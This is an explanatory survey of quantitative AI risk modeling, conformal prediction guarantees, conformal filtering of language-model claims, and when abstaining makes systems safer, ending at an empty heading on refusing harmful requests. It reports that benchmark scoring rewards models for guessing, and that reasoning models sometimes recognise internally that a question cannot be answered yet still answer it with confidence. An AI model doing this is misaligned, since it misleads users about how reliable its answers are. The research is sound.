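Researchers who model the risks of AI also rely on experts, usually without a record to score them against. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) estimates the annual damage from a type of attack by multiplying four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage if it does. Experts estimate how these factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They revise their answers after a group discussion.

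Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this method to nine types of cyberattack. They used human experts for only one, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. They approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates per round, covering ten factors at five levels of AI capability.

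The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities also grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable. Some of this may only be because probabilities, unlike quantities, can't exceed 1.

The product of the four factors is less certain than any one of them. If each factor is known to within a factor of three and their errors are independent, the product is known to within roughly a factor of nine. If all four errors are in the same direction, the product could be off by a factor of 81.

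The researchers also asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five cybersecurity experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average, but its estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The two groups' estimates of how much AI increases total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts agreed with one another more than the humans did, so they would score higher if sharpness were the only measure. But one model played all five, so they may agree because they share the same mistakes.

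Murray and colleagues had no outcomes to compare against, so they checked whether experts far from the group's average also gave wider ranges, as people who recognise that their view is unusual might. The correlation ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts, with a mean of 0.38. This tests coherence, and the researchers note that the whole group might be far from the truth.

The final simulation draws on all nine experts equally. Many experts fail Cooke's accuracy test in fields with better data, so some of these nine would probably fail it too, but nobody can tell which. Some evidence suggests that specialists can spot bad figures for attacks carried out without AI. When the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, the reviewer disputed all three. No comparable check exists for estimates of the effects of AI models that nobody has built yet.

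Researchers can compare a flood model with flood records, but they can't check AI risk models this way because the catastrophes those models describe haven't happened. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts discussed this problem. One of its suggestions is to test parts of a model against trials that measure how much AI helps novice hackers.

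Such trials could also provide calibration questions. Experts would predict the results before seeing them, and analysts could weight the experts by how well they did. But someone who can predict what novices do in a trial may not be able to predict what criminal groups will do with a future model. The extra questions would also lengthen a process that already takes weeks or months, and Hanea and Nane describe Cooke's method as "fairly demanding" even without them in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*. For now, Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they published partly so that experts can see where they disagree.

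### Information that can change a decision

Even a very uncertain estimate can settle a decision. Suppose a regulator blocks any system likely to cause more than $1 billion of damage a year. An estimate of $2 million to $200 million is enough for the regulator to approve the system, although its ends differ by a factor of 100. The ends of a $0.9 billion to $1.1 billion estimate differ by a factor of only about 1.2, but that estimate leaves the regulator undecided.

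An estimate's informativeness also depends on whether it gives an upper or a lower bound. Jackson and colleagues point out that many risk models in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the ways in which harm could happen. A finding that a system will cause at least $300 million of damage can't show that the damage will stay under $1 billion, however precise the figure is. The same model might still be good enough for choosing between safeguards, since two models can give different estimates of the total damage but the same result for which safeguard would reduce it most.

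Decision theorists measure this kind of relevance by the value of information, which is how much better off a person would be, on average, if they saw a result before choosing. For example, an operator who gains 1 each time a system works and loses 99 each time it fails should use the system only if its failure rate is below 1%. In each row of the table, the operator thinks two failure rates are equally likely, and a perfect test would reveal which is correct.

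| Possible failure rates | Information from the test | Average gain per use without the test | Average gain with the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% or 1.4% | 1 bit | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.2% or 0.6% | 1 bit | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Both tests provide one bit of information, but only the first can change what the operator does. The second would be useful to an operator who loses 199 per failure, because that operator's limit is 0.5%. Murray and colleagues recommend choosing experiments by their value of information and using the risk model to find the factors whose uncertainty contributes most to the upper end of the estimate.

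A general-purpose score can't replace this calculation, because it also counts improvements in prediction that don't affect the decision. Learning whether a failure rate is 40% or 60% improves the expected Brier score by 0.01, about 280 times as much as learning whether it is 0.2% or 1.4%. But the operator would leave the system off at either 40% or 60%.

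## When do conformal guarantees produce empty answers?

Conformal prediction achieves validity by making its prediction sets as large as needed to reach the chosen coverage probability, which sometimes means including every possible answer. This can happen when there is too little data or the guarantee is too strong, even if the model is good. It can also happen with plenty of data if the model's scores don't separate right answers from wrong ones.

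### Split conformal prediction

The most common version, split conformal prediction, trains a model on one part of the data and uses the other part, called the calibration set, to measure how far off the model's predictions tend to be. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a doctor who wants to tell patients how much a drug will lower their blood pressure. Suppose the doctor has a trained model and a calibration set of nine patients who have already taken the drug.

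1. The doctor uses the model to predict each calibration patient's result and records the size of each miss.
2. Sorted from smallest to largest, the misses are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 14 mmHg.
3. For n calibration cases and an allowed error rate α, the doctor takes the miss in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. For 80% coverage, the position is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth miss is 9 mmHg.
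4. The doctor adds and subtracts that number from the prediction for a new patient. If the model predicts a fall of 15 mmHg, the interval runs from 6 to 24.

This works because, if the patients are exchangeable, the new patient's miss is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all ten. It therefore has an 8/10 chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case the interval contains the true result. The argument holds whatever the quality of the model, which affects only the width of the intervals.

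For a classifier, the score could be 1 minus the probability the model gave the correct label. The prediction set then contains every label whose score is no higher than the threshold.

### How much data a guarantee needs

If the doctor asks for 90% coverage, the position is 9, which corresponds to the largest miss, and the interval widens to run from 1 to 29 mmHg. At 95%, the position is 9.5, which rounds up to 10, but there are only nine misses. The only interval that keeps the guarantee then runs from minus infinity to plus infinity.

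In general, the position has to be at most n:

(n + 1) × (1 − α) ≤ n, which rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1

Guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% requires at least 9 calibration cases, 5% requires 19, 1% requires 99 and 0.1% requires 999. With fewer, every prediction set contains all possible answers, however good the model is. With exactly the minimum, the threshold is the largest prediction error among the calibration cases, so one outlier can make every interval very wide.

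Some software hides this problem by returning a finite interval anyway. In *pyconformal*, Manokhin (2026) audited thirteen packages while presenting a competing one. By default, the forecasting libraries statsforecast and mlforecast built their 90% intervals from only two past errors. Even using the larger of two errors gives a coverage probability of only 2/3, and in tests the intervals contained the truth 63% to 65% of the time. A third library, Darts, reached 75% with three errors. None of the three warned the user. The basic split conformal routines of the main libraries passed every coverage test.

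Manokhin found a related fault in software for adaptive conformal inference, a variant for data that change over time. After each miss, the method lowers the error rate used to set the next interval, which makes that interval wider. If the rate falls to zero or below, the next interval has to be infinite. The library MAPIE doesn't let the rate fall below zero, so a miss near that limit has less effect than it should. On three drifting sequences with a 10% target, MAPIE's intervals missed 14%, 20% and 33% of the time. Without the limit, occasional infinite intervals kept the miss rate at about 10%.

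A method can also reach any coverage probability without data or a model. To get 95%, it outputs every possible answer 95% of the time, chosen at random, and an empty set the other 5%. Barber and colleagues call this meaningless because it reveals nothing about the data. With ten labels, its sets contain 9.5 labels on average, so it looks slightly more precise than a method that always lists all ten.

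### Why no method can promise coverage for every individual

The doctor's 95% is an average over patients. If 5% of patients are under 25, the intervals could be wrong for all of them and right for everyone else. Rafe and Das (2026), in *CHOIR*, found this problem in data on 4.04 million Texas road crashes. Their seven models predicted which of five injury levels, from none to fatal, the police had recorded for a driver. With a single threshold for everyone, all seven reached 90% coverage overall, but one model's prediction sets contained the recorded level for only 37.4% of drivers who weren't wearing seat belts or other restraints.

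Patients would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. The coin flip provides one, since it has the same 95% chance of listing the right answer for each patient. Vovk, and later Lei and Wasserman, proved that no method can do much better without assumptions about the data. In Barber and colleagues' version of the result, any method that guarantees coverage at every input for every data distribution has intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. The exceptions are inputs with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

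The reason is that a finite dataset can't rule out surprises at an input it doesn't contain. No two patients are identical if they are measured precisely enough. There could be a world identical to ours except that the drug always lowers blood pressure by exactly 90 mmHg in patients within a tiny range around this one. If the range is small enough, the doctor's data almost certainly include nobody from it, so they would look the same in both worlds. The method must therefore produce the same intervals with the same probabilities in both. The guarantee requires the interval to include 90 at least 95% of the time in the imagined world, so it must do so in ours as well.

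The same argument applies to every other number. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states that, at every input, each possible answer must be in the set with probability at least 1 − α. So with ten labels and a 95% guarantee, the set must contain at least 9.5 labels on average, which is exactly what the coin flip achieves. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) derives the impossibility from classical results about statistical tests.

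Assumptions can make a coverage guarantee for each individual useful again. Tibshirani and colleagues give the textbook case of linear regression, in which outcomes scatter around a straight line with the same bell-shaped error everywhere. The standard interval is then finite and valid at every input, because each patient's result provides information about all the others. The guarantee no longer holds if the real relationship is curved or some patients vary more than others. A model builder who wants coverage for each individual must therefore either make an assumption that might be false or accept a prediction set that rules out almost nothing.

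### Guarantees for groups

A less ambitious goal is to guarantee 95% coverage for every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients, however anyone defines it. The simple way is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. Even if all the errors fall in one such group, they amount to 0.5% of all patients, or at most 5% of the group. Barber and colleagues proved that no method with this guarantee can produce substantially shorter intervals. This approach also needs at least 199 calibration cases instead of 19, and its intervals are usually much wider than ordinary 95% intervals.

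If the user names the groups in advance, the method can calibrate separately within each group, as long as each has enough cases. Rafe and Das did this for four groups of drivers. Coverage was between 89.8% and 90.7% for every model in every group, but the sets for motorcyclists and unrestrained drivers spanned an average of 3.6 to 4.6 of the five injury levels. Separate calibration fixed the validity problem and revealed that the models' predictions for these drivers were not very informative, which the single threshold had concealed.

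Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, warn that dividing a small or moderate sample into many small groups may not produce useful prediction sets. Rafe and Das had seen this problem in earlier work on survey data, where calibrating separately for groups with only 32 to 355 calibration cases worsened the trade-off between efficiency and fairness.

Groups can also overlap. A doctor might want coverage for "patients similar to you", with a different group around each patient. The achievable intervals then depend on how flexible the collection of groups is, which Barber and colleagues measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the groups can divide up in every possible way. If patients count as similar when their measurements lie within some distance of each other, the VC dimension is the number of measurements per patient plus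 one. Under a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, a doctor with 1,000 patients on file can do no better than the simple method if similarity depends on more than 2,000 measurements. With only a few measurements, the doctor can get close to the best possible intervals of this type, provided the groups aren't too small.

Lee and Ren's method instead averages the error rate over nearby inputs and then limits the typical size of these local rates, giving more weight to high ones. The guarantee is weaker for any single patient, but it holds exactly for a finite sample and without assumptions about the distribution.

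### How claims are filtered from a language model's answer

Listing every possible answer to an open question would be impractical, so *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) applies conformal prediction to language models by treating an answer as a prediction set. In the paper's example, the question is where Abraham Lincoln was born. The answer "Kentucky" corresponds to the set of all more specific statements that imply it, including the correct "Sinking Spring Farm, Hodgenville, Kentucky". The set contains the truth exactly when the answer is correct, and a vaguer answer corresponds to a larger set.

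To make an answer safer, the method therefore makes it less specific by deleting claims:

1. A language model splits each answer into separate claims and gives each one a confidence score.
2. For each calibration question, the method finds the lowest threshold above which every claim is correct, using answers that someone has checked.
3. It sorts these thresholds and takes the one in position (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up, as before.
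4. For each new answer, it deletes every claim that scores below that threshold.

The guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − α, every claim left in the answer is correct. This is stronger than a guarantee that 95% of the remaining claims are correct, because a single error makes the whole answer count as a failure.

Suppose a calibration answer contains true claims with scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and a false claim with a score of 0.6. Its threshold is just above 0.6, so the method would delete the false claim and the true claim at 0.5. If the false claim had scored 0.95, the threshold would be above 0.95 and the method would delete every claim. A few high-scoring false claims in the calibration set can leave many later answers empty.

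An empty answer counts as correct because it makes no claim that could be false. The method relies on this because some answers contain only false claims, and no threshold would be safe for them if the method couldn't delete every claim. In conformal classification, the equivalent is the set that lists every label.

Empty answers were not the norm in Mohri and Hashimoto's experiments. Filtering GPT-4's answers kept most of the claims and raised the share of fully correct answers from 30% to 80% for biographies, from 78% to 93% for factual questions and from 75% to 95% for maths problems.

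### What survives the filter

Later experiments found much heavier losses. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the method on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from reference documents. They gave the model material sufficient to answer each question, so an empty answer was a failure and not a sensible response to missing information. They proposed reporting two more numbers alongside the usual factuality rate. The non-empty rate is the share of answers with at least one claim left, and non-vacuous factuality is the share of those answers in which every claim is correct. The usual rate combines them:

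factuality = 1 − non-empty rate × (1 − non-vacuous factuality)

If only 20% of answers are non-empty and half of those contain an error, factuality is still 90%.

A non-empty answer may also be useless. For example, "Lincoln was a president" is true but doesn't answer the question of where he was born. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured sufficient correctness, the share of answers with enough correct information to resolve the question. A conditional version counts only questions for which the unfiltered answer was sufficient, which separates failures caused by the filter from those of the original model.

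At high factuality targets, the filter kept few true claims with every scoring method tested. The guarantee failed when the calibration data differed from the test data. With a threshold calibrated on GPT-4's claims and applied to those of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, factuality could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. Replacing some true claims with plausible falsehoods had a similar effect. Adding enough of these falsehoods to the calibration set as well brought factuality back to the target, but left many more answers empty.

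*Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) covers systems that search several times to answer a question, using what they find to decide what to look up next. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini, were tested on 60 questions from each of three datasets. Before filtering, between 55.6% and 76.0% of responses were fully supported, meaning that a language model acting as verifier judged every claim to be supported. Filtering at a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%, but it kept only 4.4% to 31.1% of the claims, and only 9.7% to 51.4% of the responses had any claims left.

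The results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the datasets show how differently the same target can work out:

| Dataset | Target | Non-empty responses | Claims kept | Non-empty responses that were fully supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 80% | 92.6% | 81.4% | 80.7% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78.0% | 60.3% | 89.5% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48.4% | 31.1% | 95.1% |
| Natural Questions | 80% | 64.6% | 44.7% | 70.3% |
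| Natural Questions | 90% | 32.0% | 19.7% | 73.9% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 9.7% | 4.4% | 71.7% |

On TriviaQA, a stricter target produced fewer but more reliable responses. On Natural Questions, raising the target from 80% to 95% removed nine-tenths of the claims kept at 80%. The non-empty responses were about as unreliable as before, so the method met its target almost entirely by returning empty responses. One possible reason is that the score measures how closely a claim and the question resemble a retrieved document. A false claim about the right subject can resemble the document as closely as a true one.

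In a simpler test with a single search per question, 96.3% of responses contained no unsupported claims, which met the 95% target, but only 21.0% were non-empty, and only 88.5% of those were fully supported. The 88.5% may be too high, because the 3.7% of all responses that contained an unsupported claim would make up about 18% of the non-empty ones, not 11.5%. The difference probably arises because Rehman and Yeh averaged over 100 random divisions of the same 60 questions and gave divisions with one or two non-empty responses the same weight as those with many.

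The small calibration set explains part of the loss. Each division used 30 questions for calibration. With thresholds ranked from least to most strict, a 95% target requires the one at position 31 × 0.95 = 29.45, which rounds up to 30, the strictest available. This raised the effective target to 30/31, or 96.8%, and meant that one bad calibration question could empty most of the responses. With 300 questions, the method would have used the 286th threshold and excluded the 14 strictest.

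But sample size explains only part of the loss. At a 90% target, the method used the 28th of 30 thresholds, which corresponds to 90.3%, and it still deleted between 40% and 80% of the claims.

### Ways to keep more information

Solomon and colleagues propose one repair, a guarantee that applies only to informative sets. Suppose a diagnosis has three possible labels and a doctor considers any set of one or two labels informative. If a patient's probabilities are 70%, 25% and 5%, the two most likely labels total 95%, enough for a 90% target. If the probabilities are 50%, 30% and 20%, the top two total only 80%, so the method can report that set only if patients with more certain diagnoses keep the overall error rate low enough to meet the target.

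An earlier method lowered the permitted error rate for each set as fewer cases qualified. If only 10 of 100 patients received an informative set, a permitted error rate of 10% became 1% for each of them. Solomon and colleagues instead choose the cases and sets together to get as much information as the error limit allows, and in their experiments this preserved considerably more information than the earlier method. Reporting no sets at all still satisfies their guarantee, because they define the error rate as zero in that case. If no informative set is reliable enough for any patient, reporting nothing is the only valid choice. A user therefore also needs to know how often the method reports something, as with any system that can decline to answer.

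Better scores can make conformal outputs more informative under the same guarantee. Tibshirani and colleagues show that a conformal predictor produces the smallest valid sets on average if it scores each answer by its true probability given the input. No one knows those probabilities in practice, but a score that approximates them well should produce smaller sets. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for filtering claims. Under a simplifying assumption, the best valid rule keeps each claim whose true probability of being correct is above a threshold.

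Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, train the score to keep more claims after filtering. They also let the threshold vary, because a single threshold can be less reliable for some topics than for others. Chen and colleagues found that larger models weren't consistently better scorers, and a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a statement matched or outperformed much larger language models with less than a hundredth of the computation.

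Filtering can only delete what a model has already written, and deleting one step of a maths solution can make the rest useless. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) instead chooses among complete answers. Its method multiplies the confidence scores of an answer's claims and accepts the answer only if the product is above a calibrated threshold. On biographies and maths problems, this gave more useful answers than filtering, with the same statistical guarantee. But each extra claim tends to lower the product, so the rule favours short answers. Ten claims, each with a confidence of 0.9, have a product of only 0.35. The method can also abstain, and an abstention always counts as factual.

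Another approach is to train a model to write at a requested level of factuality. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated biographies, removed the least certain facts until the share of correct facts among the rest met a target, and trained Mistral-7B on the results. When asked for 100% correct facts, the original model never achieved it, and the trained model did in 23.6% of its responses.

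This improvement falls short of a guarantee, since more than three-quarters of the responses still failed. When the target was 80%, only 18.7% succeeded, up from 15.9% without any instruction. A response with no errors also meets an 80% target, so users who wanted 80% would have met that target more often by asking for 100%, though perhaps with less detail.

### Weak models and hard data

A prediction set can be large even when the model is good. For a fair coin flip, any predictor with 90% coverage must list at least 1.8 of the two outcomes on average. A lower bound on set size would show how much of the uncertainty comes from the data and how much a better model could remove.

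Rafe and Das predicted crash injury levels with models ranging from a simple statistical formula to a large pretrained model. The simple formula's prediction sets were within 0.03 injury levels of the narrowest, which suggests that the crash records are mainly what limits how narrow the sets can be. Studies that match police reports to medical records have found that the two agree on the injury level only about half the time.

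If an analyst specifies how such reporting errors arise, Rafe and Das can calculate a minimum width that the errors impose on any valid predictor. They also prove that the data can't establish a minimum without such assumptions, because what looks like noise might depend on a detail that no model has used yet.

Zhang and Bates's reduction in set size is an easier way to measure how much a particular piece of information helps. Suppose there are ten equally likely labels and the target is 90%. A predictor that knows nothing about the case needs an average of nine labels. If seeing an image reduces that to two, the gain is seven labels. The coin flip also uses nine labels on average, so its gain is correctly zero.

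Zhang and Bates connect this measure to standard information theory by giving each set a cost:

cost = number of labels in the set + (1/λ) × (1 if the set misses the truth, otherwise 0)

λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for a miss. At λ = 0.1, one miss carries the same penalty as ten extra labels, and the best set contains every label whose probability is at least 10%. The information gain at a given λ is how much new information reduces the lowest achievable average penalty. The average of this gain over all values of λ equals Shannon's mutual information, the usual measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The reduction in set size approximates the gain near the λ that matches the chosen coverage probability.

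Which information is most useful can therefore depend on the measure. For a set of images with 100 possible labels, Zhang and Bates chose features one at a time by either set size or mutual information. The 90% prediction sets contained an average of 12.7 labels when features were chosen by set size, 13.8 when chosen by mutual information and 14.2 when chosen at random. Some advantage for set size was to be expected, since the results were also compared by set size.

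Smaller sets indicate a gain only if coverage stays the same. At λ = 0.1, a predictor that misses one percentage point more often can shrink its sets by 0.1 labels on average without learning anything. Such differences in coverage are common when calibration sets are small. In some of Zhang and Bates' tests with little calibration data, a deliberately degraded version of a feature appeared more informative than the original. This error shrank as they added data.

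## When does declining to answer make a system safer?

Declining to answer is worthwhile if a wrong answer would be harmful and the system is likely to be wrong. C. K. Chow turned this idea into an exact rule for pattern-recognition systems in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970).

Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and declining costs c. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, answering costs 1 − p on average. The system should therefore answer when 1 − p is less than c, or equivalently when

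p > 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a system that sorts cases into two classes and receives a penalty of 0.2 for declining. The system should answer if either class has a probability above 80%, and it makes no difference whether that probability is 88% or 96%. If the penalty is above 0.5, the system should always answer, because one of the two classes must have a probability of at least 50%. If there is no penalty, the system should answer only when it is certain.

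The penalty for declining can vary from case to case, as it does in the general form of the rule in *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023). For example, a diagnostic tool might decline more often when a specialist is on duty than at night, when none is available.

Chow's rule also assumes that the system's probabilities are correct. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when those probabilities contain errors and proposes a separate threshold for each class.

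### How the cost of error changes the ranking

Terven and colleagues use the same idea to score language models. They choose a threshold t, which equals 1 − c in Chow's rule, and calculate

utility = ((1 − t) × right answers − t × wrong answers) / all questions

An unanswered question scores zero, so answering raises the expected score only if the answer's chance of being right is above t. A wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains at t = 0.5, and nine times as much at t = 0.9.

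Suppose three models take a test of 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective risk | Utility at t = 0.5 | Utility at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 0 | 20% | **0.30** | −0.10 |
| B | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 0.23 | **0.03** |
| C | 0 | 0 | 100 | undefined | 0 | 0 |

Ranking the three models requires deciding how bad a mistake is. Model A is best if t is below 0.64, and model B is best between 0.64 and 0.96. Above 0.96, where a mistake is more than 24 times as bad as a right answer is good, the best model is the one that never answers.

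Selective risk is not enough to answer the question either. It is undefined for model C, and it means little for a model that gives very few answers. When Terven and colleagues set t to 0.85, a filter based on the original model's confidence released answers to only 2 of 2,000 trivia questions. Both were right, so its selective risk was 0%. A separately trained selector released answers to 20.9% of the questions. Its selective risk was 11.3%, but its utility was about 50 times the filter's.

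### The curve of risk against answer rate

A system that scores its confidence in each answer can trade selective risk against answer rate by moving its threshold. Plotting selective risk at every answer rate gives a curve. If the confidence score is good, the curve stays low until the answer rate is high, because the system withholds its wrong answers first. Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk across all answer rates.

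Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this area gives too much weight to confident mistakes. They propose dividing the number of mistakes by the number of all cases, answered or not, before averaging. Suppose a system ranks four answers by confidence and exactly one of them is wrong. The two averages depend on where the mistake falls in the ranking:

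| Position of the wrong answer | Average selective risk | Average share of all cases that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st (most confident) | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| 2nd | 0.27 | 0.19 |
| 3rd | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| 4th (least confident) | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Moving the mistake from first place to second lowers average selective risk by 0.25, but moving it from third to fourth lowers it by only 0.08. At the strictest threshold the system gives only one answer, so a mistake there makes the selective risk 100%. Each one-place move improves the measure in the last column by the same amount. Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and switching measures substantially changed the scores' rankings on five of them.

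Selective risk is still the right figure for a patient who has received a diagnosis and wants to know how far to trust it. A hospital may care more about how many undetected mistakes to expect among all its patients, and about the answer rate.

### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalise mistakes more than abstentions. Kalai and colleagues' *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that this makes guessing the best strategy, because a right answer earns a point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. This scoring corresponds to t = 0 in the formula above. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that the paper examines grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" a lower score than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

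Kalai and colleagues argue that developers end up with models that hallucinate, or confidently state plausible falsehoods, because they choose models and training methods by these scores. The problem starts in the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that, under simplifying assumptions, a calibrated model at this stage will have an error rate on facts at least about equal to the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, at least about a fifth of the birthdays the model gives should be wrong.

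Later training can correct hallucination by teaching the model to abstain. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) notes that a system that never hallucinates is easy to build with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, as long as it replies "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be perfectly reliable but useless for nearly every question.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), an article that accompanied the paper, compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

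| Model | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% |

The older model, o4-mini, has higher accuracy than the newer model but makes almost three times as many mistakes. It would score lower than the newer model if the penalty for a mistake were more than about 1/25 of the credit for a right answer. The newer model declines to answer more often, but more than half of the answers it gave were wrong. At t = 0.5, it would score slightly below a model that never answered.

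Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the instructions would give the scoring rule: 1 point for a right answer, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". A model that doesn't know the penalty can't tell how cautious to be, and no single level of caution suits every penalty. If the penalty is stated, the same model can adjust its caution and do well under all of them.

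The 2026 paper tested whether stating a penalty for mistakes would encourage developers to adopt a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if it judges the answers inconsistent. The test used GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Under ordinary grading, the safeguard lowered all four models' scores, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. With a stated penalty of 1 point per mistake, it raised all four scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, every model without the safeguard scored below zero, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

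Stating the rules can also improve a cautious model's plain accuracy. GPT-5-mini left 63.2% of questions unanswered under the ordinary instructions. When instructed to make its best guess, it left 1.5% unanswered, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%.

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a penalty for a wrong answer when they ask a question. A model can therefore follow stated penalties perfectly and still misjudge how much a mistake would matter to a particular user.

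### Questions that have no good answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question lacks information needed to answer it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram, and who asks how much to give but doesn't mention the dog's weight. The benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with false premises or unknown answers. The researchers made others by deleting necessary information from maths and science problems.

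One study tested 20 models and measured how often each abstained when it should. A model that always abstained would score 100% on this measure, so the study also measured what share of abstentions were appropriate. That share was generally high, and the models' main fault was answering when they should have abstained. Scores on the first measure ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on one medical dataset, and larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

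Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average, although it improved their accuracy on answerable questions. Reasoning models often invented missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models can internally recognise that a problem is unsolvable and still fail to abstain.

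This fits Kalai and colleagues' argument, because training for reasoning usually rewards only right answers. The developers of one family of models released a version after each training stage, and the stage that used such rewards reduced abstention. The 24% figure comes from only two reasoning models, and all the models in the benchmark are now old, so the figure is better evidence about that kind of training than about current systems.

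### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to decide when to abstain, or let it answer every question and withhold the answers that fall below a confidence threshold. These approaches are hard to compare because they usually produce different answer rates. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) illustrates this with two imaginary models. One answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while the other answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The first makes fewer mistakes and the second gives more right answers, but we can't tell from this which is better at deciding when to abstain, because the second might also get 99% right if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

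The paper therefore compares methods at the same answer rate. For each trained model, it sets the confidence threshold so that the alternative answers equally many questions. It does this for three methods of abstention training, each applied to three models on three sets of factual questions. The table gives the average selective risk:

| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with a threshold | Model trained for accuracy, then given a threshold |
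|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | **20.9%** |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | **26.0%** |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | **22.6%** |

The confidence score in the third column measures how much the model's repeated answers to the same question vary in meaning. The score in the last column comes from a small classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input.

TruthRL was the only method that beat a threshold on the original model. It gives 1 point for a right answer, -1 for a mistake and 0 for an abstention. To find out why it did better, the researchers separated the mistakes a model avoids by abstaining from those it avoids by answering correctly. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong and then withholds 30 answers, 25 of which were wrong. That leaves 15 mistakes in 70 answers, a selective risk of 21%. If training also corrects 5 of those mistakes, 10 remain and the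 risk falls to 14%.

TruthRL's advantage came from corrected answers. Of the answers it withheld, 84.3% would have been wrong, compared with 84.6% for the threshold in the third column. After learning to abstain, the model could answer more questions correctly but was no better at detecting its own errors. Training the original model only for accuracy and then adding a threshold did slightly better than TruthRL on average, though it scored higher in only 17 of 27 individual comparisons.

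A threshold also lets a developer adjust a system's caution to the stakes, as Chow's rule requires. Retraining TruthRL with different rewards for abstaining changed its answer rate by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine settings, so a developer who wanted one version for trivia and a more cautious one for medicine would probably need a method other than changing this reward.

Terven and colleagues also got their clearest results from choosing among finished answers. On trivia questions, replacing a filter based on the model's own confidence with their trained selector raised the average answer rate from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Training the model itself gave inconsistent results.

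On the researchers' other set of questions, 43% of the answers the selector released were wrong, and never answering beat every method, including the selector. The selector again ranked right answers above wrong ones better than the original filter did. But the researchers had calibrated its probabilities on the trivia questions, and on this other set it released answers that were much less reliable than the threshold required.

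### Refusing harmful requests

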